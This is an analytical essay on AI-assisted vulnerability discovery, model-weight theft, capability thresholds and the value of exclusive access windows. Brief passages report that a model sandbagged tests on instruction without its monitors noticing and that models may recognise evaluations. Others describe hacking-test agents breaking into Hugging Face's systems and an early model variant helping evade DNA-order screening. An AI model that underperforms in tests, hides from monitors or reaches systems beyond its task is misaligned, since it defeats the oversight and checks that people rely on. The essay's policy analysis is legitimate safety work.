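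Firefox shows how quickly defenders can find and fix flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version. It fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. This is close to the best case, because Mozilla controls the code and can release a new version whenever it likes, and most copies of Firefox update themselves.

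Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, is a harder case. It is also the only part of the project that outsiders can measure. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves some of the totals for 22 May. The November column comes from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

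| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The models could evidently find flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported, even with no new reports.

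*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, calls the results a failure and counts only 217 fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure includes the flaws Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, and those fixes may be most of the benefit.

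VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. Few flaws would be exploited in either case, so the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

### When did others get a comparable model?

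The window was shorter than these seven months, and its length depends on which models count as comparable. If GPT-5.5 counts, there was hardly any window, because OpenAI also started selling it in April. But OpenAI's safeguards should have stopped most customers from using it for attacks.

The first model without such a barrier was probably GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published around the end of August, nearly five months after Glasswing began. If maintainers worked at a steady pace from May, they had patched roughly 400 of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard by then. Most of the reported flaws were still open.

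OpenAI has generally restricted what its models will answer rather than who can use them. Since February 2026, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme has let security workers who verify their identity get help with tasks that OpenAI's filters block for other customers. In April the programme added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for approved users that refuses fewer security requests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a similar scheme for its public models.

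OpenAI's approach can reach a security consultant or a small hospital's IT department, which would never have been among 50 hand-picked partners. But the defenders' exclusive access depends entirely on the filters, and an attacker who gets around them has the same capabilities as the verified defenders. Rivals can also buy access and distil the model. Theft of the weights would defeat either approach.

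### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A flaw remains dangerous until the people who run the software install a fix. Before they can do that, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it, and write and test the fix. Exclusive access to a better model greatly speeds up the first step but speeds up the later ones much less.

By convention in the software industry, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If users then need the conventional 45 days to install the fix, the process takes 59 days from the report. In a 90-day window, only flaws reported in the first 31 days would be fixed on users' systems before attackers had the model. Doubling the window to 180 days would give defenders 121 days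 to find and report such flaws, almost four times as long.

The two-week average is probably too optimistic, because it can only include fixed flaws. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws by 2 November. Even if all of those were among the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 61% of the May reports were still open more than five months later. The true share may be lower, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports concerned minor flaws or mistakes, but six months is clearly not enough time to fix everything.

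One reason is that people have to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. External security firms confirmed 94% of those they checked, but maintainers can be harder to convince. According to Cornelißen, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and ended up with one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck says that the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

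More staff would help. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster mainly because they were fixing their own code. Cornelißen's firm, which runs a much smaller scanning project, checks and proves every finding before reporting it. The firm says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. Nobody has shown that this approach would work for 38,000 flaws. Still, if Anthropic paid for a few hundred more people to check and fix flaws, that might well do more for open-source software than an extra month of secrecy.

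### Systems and people the window doesn't reach

A published fix doesn't protect a machine until somebody installs it. wolfSSL's developers can correct their library in a day, but every manufacturer that put it in a router or a car has to prepare its own update. Some of those manufacturers have stopped supporting the product or gone out of business. Extra months help the owners of these devices only if they use the time to replace or disconnect them.

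Attackers can also study a published fix and target people who have not yet installed it. Anthropic notes that much of the harm from hacking comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Cloud companies largely avoid this problem because they can fix their own servers before telling anyone.

Organisations outside the programme also get less from it. They benefit when a partner fixes a product they use, such as Windows or a Cisco router, but nobody scans the software they wrote themselves, such as a regional water company's old in-house programs. Adding partners would get more of this software scanned, but each one brings more employees and accounts that an attacker could use to reach the model. A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account.

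Delays in fixing a flaw also make it more likely that someone else will find it. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 between early September and early November. Some of these may be earlier reports that Anthropic only sorted that autumn. But if honest researchers keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers probably do too.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

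PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 it had two critical flaws, called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

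A new generation of models can make an old, apparently harmless bug dangerous. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks on PHP flaws that were more than a decade old. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, writes that researchers noticed the flaws in 2024 but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that PHP's developers had known about one of them for two years but work on it had stalled for months. Lists of bugs that developers decided not to fix may be among the first places a thief with a stolen model would look.

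Calif told PHP's developers privately, which gave them some months to prepare. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that news of the flaws leaked one day before the planned release. The fixes came out on 21 October, but Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt came before the public leak, so either the information had leaked earlier or somebody had found a flaw independently.

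After the release, attackers and defenders raced in public. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attempts began shortly after the fixes appeared and that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) recounts that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

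By late October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found none of the feared mass attacks. Fast patching probably helped prevent them, but the flaws may also have been hard to exploit widely, since an attack worked only under the right conditions. The case therefore can't settle whether defenders can now patch such flaws before attackers exploit them widely. In November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

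PHP's defenders needed months to write fixes before attackers found the flaws, then a few days to install the fixes on well-run servers. Exclusive access can give defenders those months, but it can't protect servers during the days of installation, because publishing an open-source fix shows everyone where the flaw was. Writing the fixes would also have taken less time if somebody had paid for the work in 2024. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report and try to reproduce it themselves.

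### How long hardening takes in different fields

Software is the field in which defenders can act fastest. The table gives rough orders of magnitude for others.

| Field | Feasible in three to six months | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and cloud services | Fixing and installing updates for most known serious flaws | Redesigning code so that whole kinds of flaw disappear |
| Open-source and business software | Fixing the worst flaws; updating well-run systems | Clearing the backlog; replacing unsupported devices (years) |
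| Industrial systems | Taking controllers off the internet; limiting remote access; practising manual operation | Replacing equipment (often 10 to 20 years) |
| Cryptography | Fixing faulty encryption software | Replacing an encryption method everywhere (about a decade) |
| Biological defence | Tightening checks on DNA orders; buying protective equipment | New vaccines and drugs (about a year at the very best) |

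Three months makes a big difference for browsers and cloud services, as Firefox shows. For open-source and business software, it is enough time to deal with the worst flaws if defenders start with those. Six months is much better than three because it leaves time for flaws found in the second and third months to get through the whole process.

Power stations and factories can't shut down whenever a fix comes out, and a faulty update can damage equipment or hurt someone, so operators often wait for planned maintenance, which may come once a year. Three months of exclusive access would end before many of them had their next chance to patch, but it would be long enough to put barriers in front of vulnerable machines. AI can help decide where to put them, and Anthropic and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have tried using it to find weaknesses that attackers of critical infrastructure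 might exploit.

In cryptography, the value of exclusive access depends on whether the model finds a mistake in a program or a weakness in the mathematics. The wolfSSL flaw was a mistake in a program, which its developers could correct. If a model broke a widely used encryption method, the banks, browsers and governments that use it would have to switch to a new one. NIST, the American standards institute, published its first methods designed to resist quantum computers in 2024 and has proposed phasing out the old ones by 2035. Three to six months would cover only a small part of a switch that takes eleven years. A new method also wouldn't protect messages that a spy had already recorded. For a weakness in the mathematics, the main benefit of exclusive access would be an early warning, so that the most sensitive users could switch first.

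A short window achieves least, compared with the possible harm, in biology. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was a record. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, because defenders with a very good model might still not find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one. Some measures on Toner's list are quicker, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. A government with rules already drafted could probably bring in screening within six months, but one starting from nothing would probably need most of that time for the legislation. Her list also includes better disease monitoring and treatments that work against many viruses, which would take years.

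A few extra months are therefore worth most in biology if they give defenders time to finish a defence that is already under way. For example, if a vaccine factory will open in month 20, extending the window from month 18 to month 21 would let it open before the window ends, but extending it from month 6 to month 9 would not.

### Objections to restricting access

Critics argue that open-weight models make restriction pointless, because if anyone can download a similar model within months, keeping the best one private mainly inconveniences honest users. In May 2026, as Anthropic acknowledged, many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, and defenders could use them without special access. Epoch AI found a spike in the flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and attributed part of it to AI making flaws easier to find. This suggests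 that hardening now extends far beyond one company's private programme.

The reply is that the window was always meant to be temporary. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking, which is roughly as long as Firefox and the cloud companies needed. Public models were also much worse at turning a flaw into a working attack, the ability defenders most want to keep from attackers. I find this reply convincing when the model really is more capable than any other.

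Delaying a theft helps defenders much less when a competitor sells an equally good model, because defenders then have exclusive access only until the competitor's safeguards fail.

Restriction also concentrates power. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and most of the launch partners were among the largest American technology companies. For some months, these partners could find flaws in their own and other people's products, and secure their software while smaller competitors waited. Pilz and colleagues expect the first company with a new capability to face less competition, or even hold a monopoly, until others catch up. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a broader case against heavy restrictions. Nuclear non-proliferation took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, and it was enforceable only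 because bombs need enriched uranium.

That comparison fits a permanent government ban better than a few months of limited access. Toner also supports limited access for a few months but opposes indefinite control. A fixed end date, a wider choice of partners and public records would reduce the unfairness. As a public record, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the code. This makes it harder to rewrite the record later, but it doesn't cover what the partners find, and it gives outsiders no say in who gets access.

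### When a theft ends the window

Defenders may not notice that a model's weights have been stolen, because copying them leaves the original in place. If a thief copies the weights in month 2, defenders can still be following a plan that assumes exclusive access until month 5. They may then make decisions that are sensible only if no attacker has the model, such as leaving a difficult but dangerous flaw for month 4 because an easier one is quicker to fix, or telling industrial operators to wait for their next maintenance period.

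Anthropic's figures from May show that six weeks into Glasswing, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Another 827 had been confirmed but not yet reported. That left 1,282 flaws that, as far as Anthropic knew, were still open. Somebody who stole the model that day could have used it to search the same code for them. Up to 175 of these flaws rested on the model's judgment alone, so some may not have been real. The thief wouldn't have found all the others, but would have needed only a few.

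Defenders might not notice even when the thief started to use them. An attack on a secret flaw, like the attempt on PHP on 17 October, looks much the same whether it comes from a leak, an independent discovery or a stolen model. Attacks on several unpublished flaws from one developer's list would be a stronger sign that somebody had taken the list or the model, but a careful spy would avoid that pattern. Mandiant's median time to detect an espionage breach is 122 days, which is most of a five-month window.

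Defenders can't be sure they still have exclusive access, so they should first fix the flaws that would do the most damage, even when they could fix more flaws sooner by starting with easier ones. They can also start early on measures that help whichever flaw an attacker uses. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough records of network activity. Those records may also help investigators work out later when exclusive access ended.

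## At what level of capability does the date of a theft begin to matter?

For misuse, the date of a theft begins to matter once the stolen model can help someone do serious harm that freely available models can't help with. Developers call such a level of ability a capability threshold. A criminal who steals a model below the threshold gets little that a free download wouldn't provide, so a few months' delay hardly matters. If the model is just above it, the thief gains a dangerous ability that almost nobody else has. Each month of delay then shortens the period of danger by a month, until somebody publishes an equally dangerous model or defenders make the ability harmless.

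Competition works differently. A company or a state that wants to catch up gains from any model better than its own, dangerous or not.

### The same delay for different generations

Suppose a developer finishes a new generation of its model every four months, and an equally good model becomes free to download eight months after each one. Generation 6, finished in month 4, is the first that can carry out a certain kind of attack, so anyone can download that ability from month 12. A thief steals one model, either one or four months after it is finished. The table shows how many months the theft gives the thief an ability that isn't yet free to download.

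| Generation stolen | Completed in month | Stolen after 1 month | Stolen after 4 months | Months of danger avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three-month delay is worth nothing for generation 5, which can't carry out the attack, or for generation 8, because everybody can carry it out by the time that model arrives. The delay counts in full for generations 6 and 7. In general, a delay matters for about *r*/*G* generations after each crossing. But if defenders made the attack impossible in month 7, delaying the theft of generation 6 from month 5 to month 8 would avoid only two months of danger instead of three.

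Above the threshold, safeguards make a theft more valuable. A developer has little reason to hold back a harmless ability, so a customer can do nearly everything with the model that a thief can. Once the ability is dangerous, the developer trains the model to refuse, filters requests and reserves some functions for approved users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. A thief with the weights can undo that improvement and get around the other safeguards.

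### What the developers' own rules require

The leading developers publish frameworks that link security to capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields. The last column gives OpenAI's ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

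| Field | High | Critical | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment | High |
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | Critical |
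| AI research | Helps as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Fully automates the research | High |

A model rated High in any field needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, both during development and after release. The 2025 framework contains no security standard for models rated Critical, and it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified one. The table of requirements also doesn't specify a class of attacker, so it leaves open whether High security should hold against a state.

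Anthropic's policy has been more explicit about which thieves it doesn't cover. Its ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, is meant to stop criminals and most other thieves, but not state hackers who specifically target the company. Anthropic (2026) records that a revision of 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out, also excluded all sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

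In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which now sets out capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that the model had crossed it, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

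The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that cross its thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate that research. SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professional attackers, while SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state-backed groups.

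So neither Anthropic's standard nor DeepMind's recommendation for weapons and hacking is designed to keep out a top-tier state. If such a state needs three extra months to steal a model, the delay is a side effect of security built against weaker thieves. The developers chose this level of security because the lower thresholds mostly concern models that could give novices and small groups abilities they lack, and a leading state already has experts. But a state that steals a model may not be able to stop it from spreading to others.

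### Hacking: a threshold crossed in 2026

The best public evidence that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is about hacking. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking, and on 1 September it announced that Astra was the first to reach Critical.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Astra took full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser when someone opened a web page. It also combined several unknown flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

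OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts helped. Its definition of Critical also requires success against "many" hardened systems, or new strategies carried out from start to finish, and its published examples cover one browser and one operating system. The rating therefore involves some judgment. A thief cares less about the rating than about what free models can do, and in July the open-weight Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models at attacking Chrome.

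A state with good hackers would gain mainly speed and scale from a stolen model. It already has a supply of unknown software flaws. China, for instance, requires companies and researchers to report the ones they find to the government. Skilled people are scarcer. The SolarWinds hackers had backdoors in 18,000 organisations but followed up in only about 200, and they ran each of those intrusions by hand. They chose the 200 for their value and may not have wanted many more, but a model that could do the manual work would have made a much longer list practical.

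A criminal gang would gain more from the same weights because it has fewer experts, but it is much less likely to be able to steal them. It would probably have to wait for a state's copy to leak, as state hacking tools have before. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack, which the US government blamed on North Korea, used one of them to disable hundreds of thousands of computers. Weights are harder to leak than a small program because of their size, and a state has good reason to guard them, since wide use would alert defenders. But a leak becomes more likely if the state shares the model with contractors or several agencies.

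The extra danger from such a theft probably lasts some months. AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag for open-weight models is a reasonable starting point, though the lag could be longer for a model as far ahead as Astra was. The threshold also rises over time, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws. An ability that was enough to break into a browser in 2026 may not work against the same browser in 2027. A model stolen late can therefore be less dangerous than the same model stolen early, even if nobody has published an equally capable one.

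OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about six months. If thresholds are that close together, the generations for which a delay matters may overlap, leaving few frontier models whose theft would be harmless.

### Biological weapons: weaker evidence and a longer danger

In biology, developers have mostly reported that they could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing had not settled whether the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High capability threshold. Seventeen months later, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, one level below Critical.

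Testers can't measure the dangerous ability directly by asking volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure related skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several such tests. In one, the model has to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A model that does well at both may still be unable to guide a novice whose cultures keep dying in a real laboratory, or it may be able to help in some way that neither test covers.

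*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent testing group SecureBio, found both gains and losses compared with earlier models, and no distinct step up in biological ability. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own results similarly, but worries that the model may have recognised the tests and deliberately done worse. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating, but isn't confident about this.

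The testing also shows what a thief could steal from a developer. SecureBio had access to the model from 26 October, three weeks before its release. One early variant, with the outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade the checks that companies make on DNA orders. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it. SecureBio also tested a variant that OpenAI never released, which had no biological safeguards for a thief to remove.

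Who gains from a stolen model depends on the capability threshold it has reached. A model at OpenAI's High level helps novices, but a state with an established weapons programme learns little from it. At the Critical level, a model also helps experts, so it makes such a state more dangerous. In March 2025, Anthropic added an intermediate threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Such a state has some scientists, has much to gain from a model that fills the gaps in their knowledge, and may be able to buy or steal one.

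If the thief is a leading state and the danger comes from novices, delaying the theft helps by leaving less time for the model to leak to them. Suppose, for illustration, that the state's copy has a 2% chance of leaking each month and that an equally dangerous model will become freely available in month 20. The chance of a leak before then is 32% if the theft happens in month 1 and 28% if it happens in month 4. The three-month delay lowers the chance by only about four percentage points, but that may matter a lot if a leak could lead to a pandemic.

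Protecting people against a known pathogen takes longer than the few days needed to patch software, so this threshold doesn't rise much from year to year. The danger from a theft ends mainly when the same help becomes available without one, which may already have happened at the High level. If the models of mid-2025 could help novices, and open-weight models were about eight months behind in biology as well, novices have been able to download a model that gives that help since early 2026. Protecting the weights of a late-2026 model would then do little to keep that help from novices, though it would still keep any greater ability out of reach. The protection matters more if open-weight developers have removed dangerous knowledge from their models, or if no model had crossed the threshold in 2025. Public tests don't settle which of these is true.

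### A threshold is more like a slope

Models rarely go from useless to dangerous in one step, so the next table replaces the sharp threshold at generation 6 with a gradual rise in the chance that an attack succeeds. Free models are again two generations behind each new model when it is completed.

| Generation | Success rate | Best free model's success rate | What a theft adds |
|---|---|---|---|
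| 5 | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| 6 | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| 7 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 8 | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| 9 | 99% | 80% | 19 points |

With a sharp threshold, a theft would add 100 points for generations 6 and 7 and nothing for the others. Without one, the total is the same but is spread over more generations. Delaying the theft of generation 5 then has some value, even though a company that defined the threshold as a 50% success rate would rate that model safe. The most damaging model to lose is generation 7, rather than the first to cross the threshold.

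Some harms have a fairly sharp threshold even though the underlying skills improve smoothly. If a novice has to complete ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. At 95% per step, all ten succeed 60% of the time. A modest improvement could therefore matter a great deal for biological weapons. The effect is weaker if the novice can repeat a failed step, and an attacker who can try the whole task many times may need only a small chance of success on each attempt.

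Better tools or further training could also take a stolen model past a threshold it was just below at the time of the theft. OpenAI's definition of Critical hacking ability, for example, refers to a model equipped with tools, and a thief can build better ones later. A developer that protects a model lightly because it tested just below a threshold is assuming that nobody will get more out of it than the testers did. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason in steps or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the effect was small.

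### Recognising a crossing too late

A developer learns that a model is dangerous by testing it, and by then the weights already exist. Astra is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company decided the night before, after a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical ability. The company only then began to put Astra under stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It paused any work on the model that didn't meet the new requirements.

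OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of tasks were still paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the new protection covered checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first finding.

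OpenAI recognised the problem before release, made it public within a day and slowed its own work. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But a thief who copied a checkpoint in July would have faced only the earlier security, and might have had a Critical model before OpenAI knew it had one. If the earlier security left a 10% chance of theft each month, recognising two months late that a model had become Critical would mean a 19% chance that its weights had already been stolen, and improving security after that would not recover them.

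Dangerous abilities may also be recognized later, because tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so such abilities could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in tests when instructed to, without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra did so without being instructed, but a low score is now weaker evidence of safety than it was.

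One remedy is to leave a safety margin by tightening security while the model is still clearly below the threshold. Anthropic's first policy required a margin large enough for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It also extended the interval between its regular tests from three months to six so that they would be less rushed. Its model generations are now four months apart, so a developer can't rely on a fixed schedule of tests to catch every model that crosses a threshold.

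The stronger security therefore has to be in place before training produces the first checkpoint that might pass the capability threshold. A delay meant to limit misuse is measured from the day that checkpoint exists, which can be before the model is finished in month 0 and well before testing ends. If the security work takes a year, as Dean estimates, it has to start about three model generations earlier, based on a forecast.

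Forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and a developer that prepares too early pays for security it doesn't yet need. Preparing too late delays development. After agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. A developer that has to pause work like this loses some of its lead over rivals, which delaying a theft is supposed to protect.

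## When could a few months decide the outcome between states?

A few months' delay would matter most between states if AI did much of the research that makes AI better. A rival that used a stolen model for research would keep whatever it discovered, whereas in most of the thefts considered so far, the rival gains some months of early access and then ends up where it would have been anyway. The leader would also pull further ahead with each month of faster research, so there would be more for a thief to take. Some writers think a short lead could then decide which country dominates the others.

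### Three months with a faster research team

The AI R&D multiplier is the factor by which using an AI model speeds up AI research. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), explains that a company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

Delaying a theft by three months denies the rival the extra progress it would have made with the stolen model in that time. Suppose the rival's own models multiply its rate of progress by 1.2, and the stolen model would multiply it by 2. With the stolen model, the rival would make 6 months' worth of progress in three months instead of 3.6, a gain of 2.4 months. If the stolen model's multiplier were 5, the rival would make 15 months' worth, a gain of 11.4 months.

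Faster research also makes a lead of a given length worth more. Suppose the rival stays six months behind. If AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.2, the leader is ahead by 7.2 months of progress at the old pace. If the factor is 5, the leader is ahead by 30 such months.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-1, that makes its research 50% faster. Its main Chinese rival is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence officers believe they can steal Agent-1, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. If they wait, they might get a better model, or they might no longer be able to break in. They eventually steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's research.

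For a rival with almost no AI help of its own, Agent-1 adds half a month of extra progress each month and Agent-2 adds two months. One month with Agent-2 therefore adds as much as four with Agent-1, which makes it tempting to wait and steal Agent-2. A developer that can keep up its strongest defences only for a limited time should save them for the period after a jump like the one from Agent-1 to Agent-2.

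### Why the thief would gain less

These figures overstate what the rival gains from the theft. The multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which a stolen model doesn't provide. If progress from computing power continues at its old pace, the rival gains only half as much overall progress, 1.2 months instead of 2.4 and 5.7 months instead of 11.4.

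AI can also speed up researchers much more than it speeds up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double the overall pace of progress. If computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor requires speeding up researchers by the square of that factor. Cotra gets a range of four to nine, and thinks the figure may by now be about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

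A model that makes researchers ten times as fast speeds up progress by less than ten times, because progress also depends on computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the pace of algorithmic progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. The table applies this formula to a thief who has no extra chips, assuming that algorithms supply half of all progress and that the thief's own models already make its researchers twice as fast.

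| Speed-up of researchers with the stolen model | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress | Gain in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (same as the thief's own models) | 1.5 | 1.2 | none |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 month |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 months |
| 30 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 7.5 months |

A developer that made its researchers ten times as fast and gave them ten times as many chips for experiments would improve its algorithms ten times as fast as before. A thief with the same model but no extra chips would improve its own algorithms only 3.5 times as fast as before.

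The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in August 2026 that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. By the same formula, a rival with equally good researchers and a tenth of the chips would improve its algorithms at about a third of the leader's pace. The months of progress such a rival gains from a theft are therefore worth less than the leader's own months. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones, partly by copying, so the formula probably overstates how much the shortage of chips holds them back.

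The gap in chips may also grow. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so an advantage in chips compounds.

Experiments also take time. A full training run lasts about three months, however fast the researchers work. A thief with three extra months could complete one full run and many smaller experiments.

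Very high multipliers can't last, either. *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical hundredfold speed-up in a field where the cost of training a given model normally halves every year. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran out of improvements. If progress stopped there, a rival with the same tools would reach the same limit later. A lead would be enormous for a few weeks or months and then shrink, so the timing of a theft would matter a great deal, but only during that period.

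### How much AI research is automated in 2026?

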